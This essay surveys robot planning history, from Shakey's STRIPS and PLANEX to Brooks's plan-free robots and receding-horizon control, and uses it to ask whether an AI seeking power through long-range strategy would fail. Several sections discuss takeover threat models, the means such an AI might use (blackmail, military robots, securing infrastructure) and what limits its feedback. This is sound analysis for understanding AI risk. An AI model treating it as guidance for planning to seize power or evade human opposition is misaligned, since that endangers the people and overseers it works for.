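# Replanning and layered control as an answer to the brittleness critique of planning

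## Plans, feedback and the question about AI

The brittleness critique of planning is the claim that action directed by a central plan fails when the world differs from the planner's model of it. Roboticists made this critique in the mid-1980s of machines that worked out a whole course of action before carrying it out. Some writers on AI now argue similarly that an AI that tried to take power through long-range strategy would fail, because the world would soon stop matching the strategy's assumptions. Engineers usually answer that the critique applies only to plans that an agent carries out without observing the world as it goes. An agent that replans often, or that combines a slow planner with fast reactions, should be able to plan far ahead and still cope with surprises. People disagree about whether this answer applies to an AI that has to work through companies, agencies or armies, where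 months can pass before anyone knows whether a move worked.

### Three drivers

A plan is a set of actions that an agent chooses in advance to reach a goal. To choose them, the agent needs a world model, which is a description of the present situation and how each action would change it. The planning horizon is how far into the future the plan extends, which may be a few seconds for a car changing lanes and ten years for a company.

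In open-loop execution, an agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions without using anything it could observe along the way. An example is a driver who memorizes every steering movement between two towns, with its timing, and then performs them in order with his eyes shut. *Feedback is central to agency*, an essay on what sets agents apart from other devices, grants that engineers could hard-code all the turns of an autonomous car that had to follow one precisely known trajectory. But small errors add up. If the memorized heading is wrong by a single degree, the car is about 1.7 metres off its line after 100 metres, which takes four seconds at 90 km/h. The driver also can't respond to disturbances, which are changes in the situation that he neither caused nor predicted, such as a gust of wind or a lorry pulling out.

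A driver with her eyes open is using closed-loop control, since she chooses each action based on what she has just observed. When a gust pushes the car a metre to the right, she sees it and steers left. She doesn't need to have predicted the gust or to know what pushed the car. Feedback mainly helps by letting an agent get by with a much worse model of the world than open-loop execution would require. It is also very old and needs very little machinery. Thermostats have it, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, in a comparison of AI agents with nervous systems, that single-celled organisms do too.

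A driver who steers back into her lane keeps the same route, but a closed bridge forces her to change it. Checking whether the bridge is still open is an example of execution monitoring, which means checking during execution whether the plan's assumptions still hold. If she finds the bridge closed and works out another route from where she is, she is replanning. Autonomous cars repeat this cycle constantly. *Feedback is central to agency* describes how the car's software observes the traffic, searches for a way to behave over the next few seconds or minutes by simulating many candidates, acts on the result, and then observes again. The essay also notes that other drivers react to the car, which makes the simulation awkward because the software's own output will alter the world it is simulating.

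Suppose a driver has his eyes open but sees the road as it was ten seconds ago. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the moment its observed result can affect a later action. At 90 km/h, a ten-second delay amounts to 250 metres of road. The driver hits things before he sees them, and the delay also causes a less obvious problem that can be shown with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the gust pushes his car one metre to the right of the lane's centre on a straight road. Whenever he sees that he is off centre, he steers gently back, moving sideways at 0.2 metres per second. A driver with a current view would be back in the centre after five seconds. The late driver does nothing for ten seconds, because his view still shows a centred car. He then steers left and reaches the centre five seconds later, but he cannot see that for another ten seconds, so he keeps steering left until the car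 is two metres left of centre. He then corrects the other way and ends up two metres to the right, and he keeps weaving between these two positions for as long as he follows his rule. If the gust was the only problem, the driver with his eyes shut would have done better, because he would have stayed one metre off centre.

So late feedback can be worse than no feedback, but he can avoid this by correcting slowly. The distance he swings to each side is his sideways speed times the delay, so if he corrects at 0.05 metres per second, he strays only half a metre either way. At that speed he needs twenty seconds of steering to get back to the centre for the first time, and more gusts may come in the meantime. He could also keep a tally of the steering he has already done and allow for it. No method lets him respond to the gust itself before his view shows it.

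### Shakey and STRIPS

In the classical sense-plan-act design for robots, a sensing system turns sensor input into a world model, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Gat describes this design in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a history and defence of a later one. Information flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Any intelligence the robot had was in the planner. Gat compares executing the plan to running a computer program, because the hard work lies in writing it.

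The standard example is Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed from 1966 through 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). It was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch feelers, a range-finder and a television camera, and it was named for the way the camera shook when the cart moved. Shakey operated in a few rooms that were joined by doorways and contained large boxes, and it was given tasks such as "push these three boxes together".

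Its planner was a program called STRIPS. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) defined the program's job as finding a sequence of operators that turns an initial world model into one in which the goal is provably true. An operator describes an action the robot can take and lists its preconditions, deletions and additions. The preconditions are the statements that must hold before the action. For example, before the robot can push one box up to another, it must be next to the first box and both boxes must be in the same room. The deletions are the statements that the action makes false, and the additions are those it makes true. STRIPS searched through chains of operators, updating the model after each, until it reached a model that satisfied the goal.

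The STRIPS model assumes that anything an operator's lists don't mention stays the same. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) described what this strong simplification left out: only one action could happen at a time, actions took effect at once, and nothing changed except through the planned actions, so there were no disturbances.

Shakey checked the results of its actions, although people often cite it as a robot that didn't. The SRI group found that the state after an action often differed from the one STRIPS had computed, so they built an execution monitor, PLANEX. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how it worked. For each point in the plan, PLANEX computed a kernel, the smallest set of statements that had to be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action, it tested the kernels from the goal backwards.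 If the goal already held, it stopped. Otherwise, it performed the action that came after the first kernel it found to hold. It could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and retry steps that had failed. If no kernel held, it called STRIPS again to find a plan that would reach any one of the kernels, so that the robot could rejoin the old plan where that was easiest.

Fikes described how he expected Shakey to bring three boxes together when its world model was wrong in three places. The model has the first box in the wrong spot, omits another box that stands in the way, and shows a closed door as open. Shakey bumps into the unknown box, backs off, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It finds nothing where the model places the first box, takes another picture, and discovers that this box is already next to the second one, so it drops the step of pushing it there.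 At the closed door no kernel holds, so STRIPS produces a five-step detour through a third room to fetch the last box. Shakey then returns to the original plan for the final push.

PLANEX was already monitoring execution and replanning in 1971 on Shakey, the robot often used as an example of planning without either. It was not the only early work of this kind. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot has to monitor its own plan when its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Nilsson (1973), in *A Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System*, deliberately mixed planning and execution at several levels.

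PLANEX could handle a narrower range of problems than this may suggest, though. All three surprises in Fikes's run were errors already in the model, and nothing moved while the robot was planning. PLANEX checked the world only between actions and assumed its sensor readings were correct. It also patched the old plan when it could instead of making a better one. This assumed, as Fikes and Nilsson later said, that replanning takes a lot of computation.

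According to Gat, research up to about 1985 dealt almost exclusively with planning and world modelling, and by then it was becoming clear that open-loop execution was inadequate in uncertain environments. One problem he identifies is that planning takes time, so the world may change and leave the plan out of date before the robot moves. Another is that if one step has an unexpected result, the robot may perform the following steps in a situation they were never meant for. Gat calls the visible symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the researcher who chases the robot to reach its emergency stop button. The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew the more radical conclusion that robots should do without central plans and central world models.

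### The argument about AI

The step from robots to AI and power goes like this:

1. Robots driven by central plans proved brittle.
2. An AI pursuing power by long-range strategy would be a central planner too.
3. So its strategies would break in the same way.

The claim about robots comes from the history above, while the claim that a power-seeking AI would be a central planner has support from people who take the danger seriously. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a commentary on an essay by Holden Karnofsky, points out that the means by which AIs are supposed to overcome humanity (bribing and blackmailing people, deploying military robots, securing their own infrastructure) seem to assume a central coordinating body with a detailed model of the world and the ability to execute coordinated plans. It identifies the same assumption in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account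 of the risk, which lists "agentic planning", the making and executing of plans on the basis of world models, among its conditions. The commentary's author is not sceptical about AI risk and only wants the assumption made explicit. The comparison with robots is affected by the description of the central body's world model as "continually-updating", because such a planner would be observing the world at least some of the time.

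Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* comes closest among published work to this conclusion, and reaches it without drawing on robotics. They argue that prediction errors grow with the planning horizon until they level off, at which point a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Strategies that run over years and involve many people lie beyond that point, so extra intelligence helps little with them. They also report that in Swedish army entrance tests, men who later headed companies with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, against about 1.2 for doctors. This is weak evidence about machines, since it covers only the human range and companies may choose their heads for other qualities.

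Barak and Edelman also make a milder claim than the conclusion above. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI could devise and carry out strategies over years, but say it would have no insurmountable advantage over humans who have AI tools for shorter tasks. This doesn't imply that the AI's strategies would fail.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that physics limits prediction. Uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially, so even an unlimited intellect cannot predict the system's future beyond some finite time. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson write that intelligence is much less useful to an agent when it cannot make better predictions and base its plans on them. Elkus (2023), in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* in The New Atlantis, attributes the difficulty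 to other people, who are hard to predict and have their own reasons to frustrate anyone who tries to use them.

### The answer and the doubt

A reader's comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay makes the central point of the reply, that people deal with weather by developing ways to handle whatever comes as well as by forecasting it better. On this view, the limits of prediction are limits on open-loop execution, which means carrying out a plan without checking the results, and the remedy is to observe more often. Engineers have two main ways of doing this. Receding-horizon control plans several steps ahead, takes only the first, observes, and plans again. A layered architecture has a slow planner that sets goals for faster layers, which react to events on their own. Both keep central planning. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Selling Nonapples*, cites the robot car Stanley as a success for the side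 in robotics that kept central models and planning. Stanley won a 2005 race over 212 kilometres of desert, although its team learned the course only two hours before the start.

If this is right, the argument about AI fails at its first step, because the robots that proved brittle did so for lack of feedback.

It is less clear that replanning works when feedback is slow. Other commenters on the same essay point out that a controller can control a chaotic system only as long as it can keep checking the system and intervening again. Stanley could do that continuously. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require, for example, setting up many companies to raise funds, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. The clearest feedback on a campaign comes on election day. Barak and Edelman also think that nobody can judge a long-term strategy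 with confidence until someone has carried it out.

Reports from an organization may also be false, which is worse than late. Elkus gives the example of the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin depended on informants, spies and senior officers, each of whom had a reason to tell superiors what they wanted to hear. A planner so far from events is likely to learn that the reports were false only when it is too late. Elkus thinks an AI that can act only through people would be in the same position.

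It is hard to judge the harm from the length of the delay alone. A ten-second delay is disastrous for someone driving at 90 km/h, but a ten-day delay would hardly matter to someone planting a forest. A delay of months in an organization could do serious harm or very little, depending on how fast the situation changes and how much the people on the spot can correct without waiting for instructions.

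## The robotics case against acting from plans

Critics who called planning brittle did not think more feedback would fix it. In 1987 the planning researcher Drew McDermott asked whether sensors were good enough yet for anyone to study how robots should combine planning with monitoring. He described three positions. A theist thinks execution monitoring is important enough, and clear enough as a problem, to work on now. An agnostic wants to wait for better sensors. An atheist thinks it is misguided to execute a plan, or to maintain one while the robot runs, and that controlling a robot means connecting its sensors to its motors with a program. Brooks (1987), in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*, replied as an atheist, rejecting monitored plans as well as unmonitored ones.

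Other critics started from how people act. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman begins with Thomas Gladwin's contrast between European and Trukese navigators. The European navigator charts a course before sailing and relates every move to it, while the navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and steers by the conditions he meets on the way.

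Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, took up her ideas and ran a small experiment. They gave three people one sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions left out a detour around a fence and named a street that had no sign anywhere near the junction. All three got there. Agre and Chapman concluded that people use a plan as one resource among several, along with whatever they can see and already know, and keep deciding what to do as they go. On this view, plans are real and useful, but they don't control what people do.

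### Four claims

The critics' case combines four claims, and feedback helps with some of them much more than with others.

The least disputed point in the robotics case is that a robot fails if it carries out a plan without monitoring it. Agre and Chapman describe the usual design as a smart planner joined to a dumb executive. The executive performs the steps, checks only the conditions the planner listed, and returns control to the planner when it gets into trouble. By 1988, they write, most of the field had accepted that blind execution could not work in a world where other processes change things unpredictably.

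The critics also said that planning takes too long. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) reviewed Shakey, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare, a robot in Toulouse. All three relied on large off-board computers and worked in specially prepared surroundings where almost nothing moved. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. The robots were still very slow. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the world model, and rather little into planning itself, so it was the whole cycle of sensing, modelling and planning that was too slow.

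The harm done by slow planning depends on how often the world changes. Suppose that changes that would spoil a plan arrive at random, once every *c* minutes on average, and that the robot needs *t* minutes to sense, model and plan. The chance that the plan is still good when it is ready is e^(−t/c). For a robot that needs 15 minutes, the chance is about 95% if such a change happens every five hours on average. In a corridor where somebody gets in the way once a minute on average, it is about three in ten million, and planning again doesn't help because the next plan also takes 15 minutes. A robot that needed one second would have a 98% chance in the same corridor. These figures are invented, but they show why success in a quiet room was poor evidence that a robot would succeed in a busy one.

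A separate complaint was that stored models stop matching reality over time. Gat traces several failures of the classical design to this. The world model is meant to match the present and the plan to match the future, and the robot makes mistakes when either stops matching. The robot's place in the plan is also stored information of this kind, since moving on to step four assumes that the first three steps worked. Brooks's answer was to store as little as possible and have the robot look at the world whenever it needs to know something. He thought that complete internal models were impossible to obtain and that a competent robot didn't need them.

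Agre and Chapman add that even an accurate model can be hard to apply. If a step in the plan is to put block A on block B, the robot has to work out which block on the table is A. This is easy when every object carries a bar code, but harder with luggage in an airport or turnings on a road, where people often have to use what they know about the situation to find the right one.

The remaining claim is that any choice of the level of detail for a plan is, in Brooks's words, "bogus and arbitrary". In his example, a traditional planner gives a robot that has to cross a room a step such as "move from A to B". Researchers who built real robots found that they needed another planner to turn this step into a path around the furniture. Some added a third to decide how to accelerate the motors, and Brooks could imagine a fourth that reasoned about motor currents and voltages. In every robot he knew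 of, the designers stopped at some level and let an ordinary program do the rest.

Brooks concluded that plans help a designer or an observer to describe a robot but do nothing for the robot. To show how an observer might be misled, he imagined neuroscientists using oscilloscopes to look for the separate parts of a computer that compile, link and load its programs. They find nothing, because the hardware isn't divided that way. He suspected that dividing behaviour into planning and execution was the same kind of mistake.

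### Doing without the plan

Brooks supported this with two cases in which engineers had replaced detailed plans with feedback. In the first, industrial robot arms used position control, in which a program sent the arm a series of positions to move to. Both the model of the workplace and the arm itself had to be very precise. To stay precise, the arms had to be heavy, so that picking up a load would not change their movement much. It was nearly standard for an arm to weigh a hundred times its load, and Brooks had heard of ratios of a thousand to one.

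Under force control, the program specifies how hard the arm pushes instead of where it goes. To put a peg into a tight hole, the robot holds the peg at a tilt and pushes it sideways across the surface. When the lowest corner of the peg reaches the hole, it drops in, and the peg then slides down. The program never has the peg's exact position. Robots can assemble parts with much tighter tolerances this way than under position control.

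The second case was Marc Raibert's work on running. Most builders of walking machines had kept the machine balanced at every moment and carefully planned when and where to move each foot. Raibert built a one-legged hopping robot, and later two-legged and four-legged ones, that ran without planning where a foot would land. Separate control loops maintained the height of the hop, the forward speed and the attitude of the body.

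These are good examples of feedback doing well what a detailed model had done badly, but they are weaker evidence against planning itself. Somebody still has to choose the tilt and the push, and Brooks writes that a "planner" must arrange things so that the robot can't help but reach the goal. In both cases the engineers had stopped planning the fine movements but still planned at a coarser level.

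Brooks expected researchers to replace one level of planning after another, working upwards, until they needed no planner at all. His own robots already worked without a path planner, since one process kept reducing the distance to the target while others, running in parallel, steered around obstacles. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes a series of mobile robots built from such independent processes, which ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. His prediction was an extrapolation, because all his examples came from the bottom of the hierarchy.

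Agre and Chapman took on a somewhat higher-level task with Pengi, a program that played the arcade game Pengo. The player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes and kills hostile bees by kicking cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. In one position they describe, no cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin can line one up by kicking it so that it stops against another cube. A planner would produce four steps: walk to the left side of the cube, kick it, walk to its top, and kick it again. The executive would then have to keep checking for many things that might spoil the plan, such as the bee wandering off.

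Pengi may well make the same four moves without having a plan. At each moment it searches the screen for spatial patterns, each of which suggests an action. The executive would make the last kick because it had reached step four, while Pengi makes it because the cube is now lined up with the bee. If the bee has moved, Pengi finds a different pattern and does something else. Pengi still takes account of what might happen next, because looking ahead is built into the patterns.

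Pengi's designers acknowledged that it regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it for. They also said that many other activities do need plans, and that a harder version of Pengo might too.

### Would monitoring have been enough?

The critique seems to apply to more than open-loop execution, though Gat's verdict on open-loop execution gives some support to the narrower reading. Gat lists the slowness of planning as a separate problem, and the critics knew about monitored plans. Brooks mentions in passing that a robot might "re-invoke the planner" when a step fails, but this possibility doesn't change his mind.

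Agre and Chapman attacked what they called interleaved planning, in which the executive runs a plan until something goes wrong and then asks for a new one. They compared this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". They objected partly because it misses opportunities. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen should notice a pen on a desk just outside the door. An executive that checks only for failures would miss it, because nothing has gone wrong.

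Monitored plans were not new by then. Shakey had used PLANEX to monitor its plans since 1971, and *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) described another system that monitored and replanned, with a mobile robot as the motivating example. So the critics were not objecting only to open-loop execution, though their other objections may still have been wrong.

The comparison with the car understates what PLANEX can do in one respect. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe a robot that plans to close a window by pushing a particular box under it and climbing on the box. On the way, the robot discovers that another box is already under the window. PLANEX detects that this box will do just as well and continues from there, because the planning system has replaced the names of particular objects in the plan with variables,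 and the next step requires only that some box be under the window. The scenario was imaginary, since Shakey could not close windows, but it shows that an executive can take advantage of good luck. It can do this only when the luck completes part of the existing plan, so a ladder beside the window would not have helped.

The comparison also doesn't apply to an agent that replans on a schedule. A driver who reconsiders her route every second doesn't have to hit something before she changes course, and she will notice a shortcut as readily as an obstacle. Agre and Chapman criticized replanning only after a failure, and their objection is much weaker when replanning is frequent and takes little computation.

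Replanning therefore answers the claim about unmonitored execution, but it only partly answers the one about drifting models. If the agent observes the world before each new plan, an error in the model lasts only until the agent next observes the thing it is wrong about. This doesn't help when the observation itself is wrong. The Stanford Cart failed when the sun moved because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate of its own position, and looking at the shadows more often would not have helped. Wilkins assumed that new information would reach his system as ready-made logical statements. Brooks thought such assumptions hid the hardest part of the problem, since no perception system of the time could report what objects were present, and where, except under very controlled conditions.

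But bad sensing is just as much of a problem for robots without plans. Gat notes that a robot steering by sonar can run into a wall when the sound reflects off it at an angle and no echo comes back. The robot would do better if it remembered that a wall was there a moment ago. A robot that stores nothing can't rely on outdated information, but it also can't check a false reading against what it sensed earlier.

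The severity of the problem also depends on where the agent works. Oren Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for studying complete agents in real-world environments. It proposed operating systems and databases as additional places to test agents. An agent in a database can read a record exactly, so it has no equivalent of the missing echo. But other users can change the record a second later, and it may have been false to begin with. Evidence from robots about poor sensors therefore has little bearing on software agents, while the evidence about slow planning applies better.

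Replanning does not answer the objection that planning is slow, and in one way it makes the problem worse, because the agent has to plan more often. Faster computers help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Agre and Chapman cite Chapman's proofs that some planning problems are computationally intractable, and say that the results quickly get worse as action descriptions become more realistic. Designers can also shorten the plan, or have a faster component act while the planner is working.

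Replanning does not answer the claim about levels of detail, since each new plan uses the same kinds of step as the one before. But the claim is a weaker objection than Brooks supposed, because an arbitrary choice of level can be harmless. Drivers plan which streets to take, not which steering angles to use, and this works because they can follow a street by watching the road. Brooks's own examples suggest a reasonable rule, which is to plan down to the level where a feedback loop can reliably carry out each step. "Put the peg in the hole" is a good step only for a robot with force control. "Win the election" would be a bad step for almost anyone, because no known procedure reliably achieves it.

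### How far robots got without plans

Brooks thought experiments could settle his disagreement with McDermott. He wrote that people should build both kinds of robot and see which worked better. At first his side did well. According to Gat, robots with Brooks's subsumption architecture sped around the laboratory while the planning robots were still working out what to do. The most capable of them was Herbert, which searched offices for soda cans and brought them back. But Herbert was very unreliable. Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task flawlessly, and by 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

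One possible reason is how the layers of a subsumption robot are connected. Each layer is a network of simple machines joined by wires, and a higher layer takes control by replacing the signal on a wire in a lower one. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley and Pipitone, who found that nobody could design the higher layers independently, because they interfered with the inner workings of the layers below. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had suggested cutting the connections and letting the layers respond to each other's effects on the world. This rarely helped, because very similar situations could mean different things in different contexts. A robot at a door with an empty gripper might be setting out to fetch an object, or might have just dropped one.

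Not all of this can fairly be blamed on the lack of a plan. Herbert had an ambitious task and found its cans with a vision system. Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, had no planner either, but its higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. It collected styrofoam cups and took them to a light bulb. Gat reports that Tooth and a similar outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. However, giving either robot a different task meant rewriting its program, because the programmers had done the planning in advance for one task. Several groups responded by putting a planner back on top of the fast reactions. Brooks dismissed such hybrids in *Intelligence Without Reason*, saying that they only pushed the limits of the reasoning system a bit further into the future.

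Matthew Ginsberg objected to "universal plans", which specify in advance an action for every situation the agent might meet, and he extended the objection to Pengi. Chapman, replying to him in *AI Magazine*, summarizes the argument as saying that such plans are exponentially large and therefore infeasible. Just 30 yes-or-no facts give more than a billion possible situations. A plan needs a separate entry for each one only in the worst case, since a single rule such as "kick any cube that is next to you and in line with a bee" covers an enormous number of them. This saving depends on simple rules existing, as they often do in an arcade game.

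Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, tried to say when such rules exist. He thought Brooks was right about a surprising amount of behaviour. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the shapes of the gap and the piece are enough to show whether the piece fits. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. He argued that, in general, an agent can do without looking ahead only if what it can perceive at the moment is enough to pick out actions with no irreversibly bad effects later.

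Kirsh listed several kinds of activity that usually fail this test. They include activities that require predicting other agents' behaviour, guarding against dangers the agent can't yet perceive, using advice or a recipe from someone else, or solving a problem before acting, as well as creative activities such as language and music. In one of his everyday examples, serving tea, someone has to know how many people are coming and put out enough cups before pouring. Reactive control can handle the pouring, but it can't count guests who are in another room. His examples show that looking at the present scene isn't enough, though memory or advice might make a planner unnecessary.

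An AI trying to gain power would face a very different task from the jigsaw puzzle. It would have to predict people who were trying to stop it and prepare for dangers it could not yet observe, and it could not undo some of its mistakes. It would also lack the quick feedback that the plan-free robots depended on. Brooks and his colleagues had no working alternative to planning under these conditions. Their evidence suggests that the AI's plans would often go wrong, but it gives no reason to think that the AI would lose to opponents who didn't plan. The people opposing it would also have to plan under these conditions.

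## Replanning over a moving horizon, and how often to do it

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, is the standard way engineers replan on a schedule instead of waiting for something to fail. It keeps the world model and planner that Brooks wanted to remove, but discards most of each plan.

One cycle goes like this:

1. Measure the present state, x(0).
2. Use the model to search for the sequence of N actions, u(0) to u(N−1), with the lowest predicted cost.
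3. Carry out u(0) and drop the rest.
4. Return to the first step, with the horizon now one step later.

The predicted cost of a plan is

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

The stage cost ℓ penalizes each step, for example for fuel use and distance from the target. The terminal cost F penalizes the state in which the plan ends. The plan must satisfy the model, which gives each next state as x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), and any constraints, such as steering limits. The designer may also require every plan to end inside a terminal set, a region of states chosen in advance.

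A car driving towards a wall shows why a controller may need a constraint on how each plan ends. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that take off 5 metres per second every second, the car needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. A controller with a one-second horizon plans only 20 metres ahead. By the time the wall is within 20 metres, the car can no longer stop before hitting it, even if the controller replans a thousand times a second. The designer could lengthen the horizon or require every plan to end in a terminal set, which here contains the states from which the car could still stop in time. At speed v, those states are at least v²/10 metres from the wall. With this constraint, the one-second planner brakes in time, although its early plans end before the car has stopped.

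*Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) gives conditions under which a model predictive controller is stable, meaning that it brings the system to the target and keeps it there. The designer needs a simple backup controller inside the terminal set. It must keep the system in that set without breaking any constraint, and at every step it must reduce the terminal cost F by at least that step's stage cost. F is then at least as large as the total stage cost of bringing the system to the target with the backup controller alone.

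The proof compares each new plan with what is left of the old one. After the first action, the other N−1 actions are still available, and adding one backup action at the end makes a complete plan. By the condition on F, this patched plan has a cost no higher than the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken. The optimizer will find a plan at least as good, so the predicted cost keeps falling until the system reaches the target.

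This argument assumes that the model is correct, so it doesn't show that replanning makes up for a bad model. It does show that the controller changes course only when the new plan is predicted to do at least as well as the rest of the old one, because the controller scores both by the same formula.

A controller can replan many times a second. *Dynamic Locomotion in the MIT Cheetah 3 Through Convex Model-Predictive Control* (Di Carlo, Wensing and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot that used the method to decide how hard each foot should push on the ground. The controller planned up to half a second ahead and replanned 20 to 30 times a second, so it used roughly the first tenth of each plan. Its crude model treated the robot as a single rigid body and ignored the motion of the legs, but the robot still trotted, bounded and galloped, and reached 3 metres per second. Oil refineries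 use the same method on much slower processes, where a new plan every minute or so is usually enough.

### What looking again is worth

Suppose an agent is trying to stay at position 0. At each step its position changes by the action it chooses, plus a drift of 0.1 that its model leaves out, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

According to the agent's model, the best fixed plan is to do nothing for 50 steps. The drift adds up to 5 over those steps, so the agent ends up 5 away from its target on average. The noise partly cancels itself out, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4.

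If the agent instead observes its position at every step and chooses the action that should bring it back to 0, its error comes only from the latest step's drift and noise, and is 0.1 on average, give or take 0.2. The model never improves, but its errors no longer accumulate. Replanning every five steps gives an error of 0.5, give or take 0.45, just before each correction, and replanning every ten steps gives 1.0, give or take 0.63.

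The agent can also estimate the drift to within about 0.03 by averaging the differences between predicted and observed positions over 50 steps. It can then add this estimate to its model and remove most of the remaining 0.1.

The example favors replanning in two ways. First, the agent can undo a whole step's error with one action. If it could move only 0.05 per step, the drift would carry it about 2.5 away over 50 steps, however often it replanned. Second, the agent knows its exact position. Suppose instead that its position sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that fully corrects for every reading will mostly be responding to the sensor's errors, and its typical distance from 0 will be about 1.0. If it corrects for only a fifth of each reading, the typical distance falls to about 0.7.

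Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a general limit of this kind. Their result uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The left side is how much uncertainty about the system's state a controller can remove when it uses an observation. ΔH(open) is the most that any controller could remove without observing, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller's observation gives it about the state. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, states that each bit of information allows an improvement of at most one bit over open-loop control.

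For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller wants it off but can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't remove any uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A perfect sensor supplies one bit, which is enough to turn the switch off every time. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. If the controller flips the switch whenever this sensor reads "on", the switch ends up on 10% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The controller has used all the information the sensor supplied, and no other rule could do better. If there were also a button that always turned the switch off, the controller could remove the full bit of uncertainty without a sensor, and feedback would add nothing.

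The bound doesn't apply to the average error of 5 in the drift example, because entropy measures how spread out the possible positions are, not where they are centred. An agent that knew about the drift could remove that error without sensing anything, by subtracting 0.1 from every action. But if it looks only once, just before the last step, it needs at least 2.8 bits from its sensors to reduce the spread from 1.4 to 0.2. Better modelling can therefore replace feedback only for the regular part of an error, not the random part.

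The theorem covers a single round of observing and acting. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), a review, mentions an analogous result for repeated rounds in physical systems. The main lesson for how often to replan is that a new plan can't use new information without a new observation, though it may still be better than the old one if the agent had not finished thinking.

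### When a new plan has a price

In the drift example with a perfect sensor, replanning more often always helped because planning carried no penalty. Suppose the agent incurs a penalty at each step equal to the square of its distance from 0, plus a penalty of 1 for every new plan. Replanning at every step gives an average penalty of 1.05 per step. Replanning every four steps lowers the average to about 0.43, the lowest possible, and replanning every ten steps gives about 0.71. If the drift and the noise both double, the best interval falls to two or three steps. If they stay the same but the penalty for a new plan is only 0.1, the best interval is two steps.

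Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They used a simple version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished, and the world kept changing while it planned. A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between. They measured success as the share of available points an agent collected.

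Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. But cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, since they gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones. The longer planning took, the better bold agents did relative to cautious ones. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans until a particular event happened, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one opening. These did better than agents that were simply bold. Watching for an event takes much less computation than making a plan, so an agent can do it constantly.

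Replanning takes time, and it can also disrupt the work of anyone who has already acted on the old plan. Manufacturers ran into this problem with the master production schedule, which lists what a factory will finish in each coming week. Planners recompute it regularly, adding a new week at the far end each time, so it works much like receding-horizon control. They found that small changes in the input could rearrange the whole schedule and all the orders for parts that depended on it, a problem they called nervousness.

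Suppose a factory has to deliver 40 units a week. Setting up the machines for a batch costs $100, and storing a unit costs $1 a week. If the planners look three weeks ahead, the cheapest schedule is a single batch of 120 units now, for $220. Then they learn that the fourth week also needs 40 units. The cheapest schedule is now 80 units immediately and 80 in the third week, for $280. Demand in the first three weeks hasn't changed, but the supplier who was preparing parts for 120 units now has to prepare for 80. Keeping the batch of 120 and making the other 40 later would cost $320. The new schedule saves $40, so it is a mistake if changing the order costs the factory and its supplier more than that.

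One remedy is to freeze the first part of the schedule, so that planners can change only the later weeks. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, simulated different ways to do this. Freezing up to about half of the schedule raised production and inventory costs only a little, while freezing much more raised them steeply. This suggests that planners can often give other people a fair amount of certainty at little cost. However, the simulation assumed that future demand within the planning horizon was known exactly. Freezing the schedule would cost more in a factory that might lose a large customer next week.

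### Language-model agents

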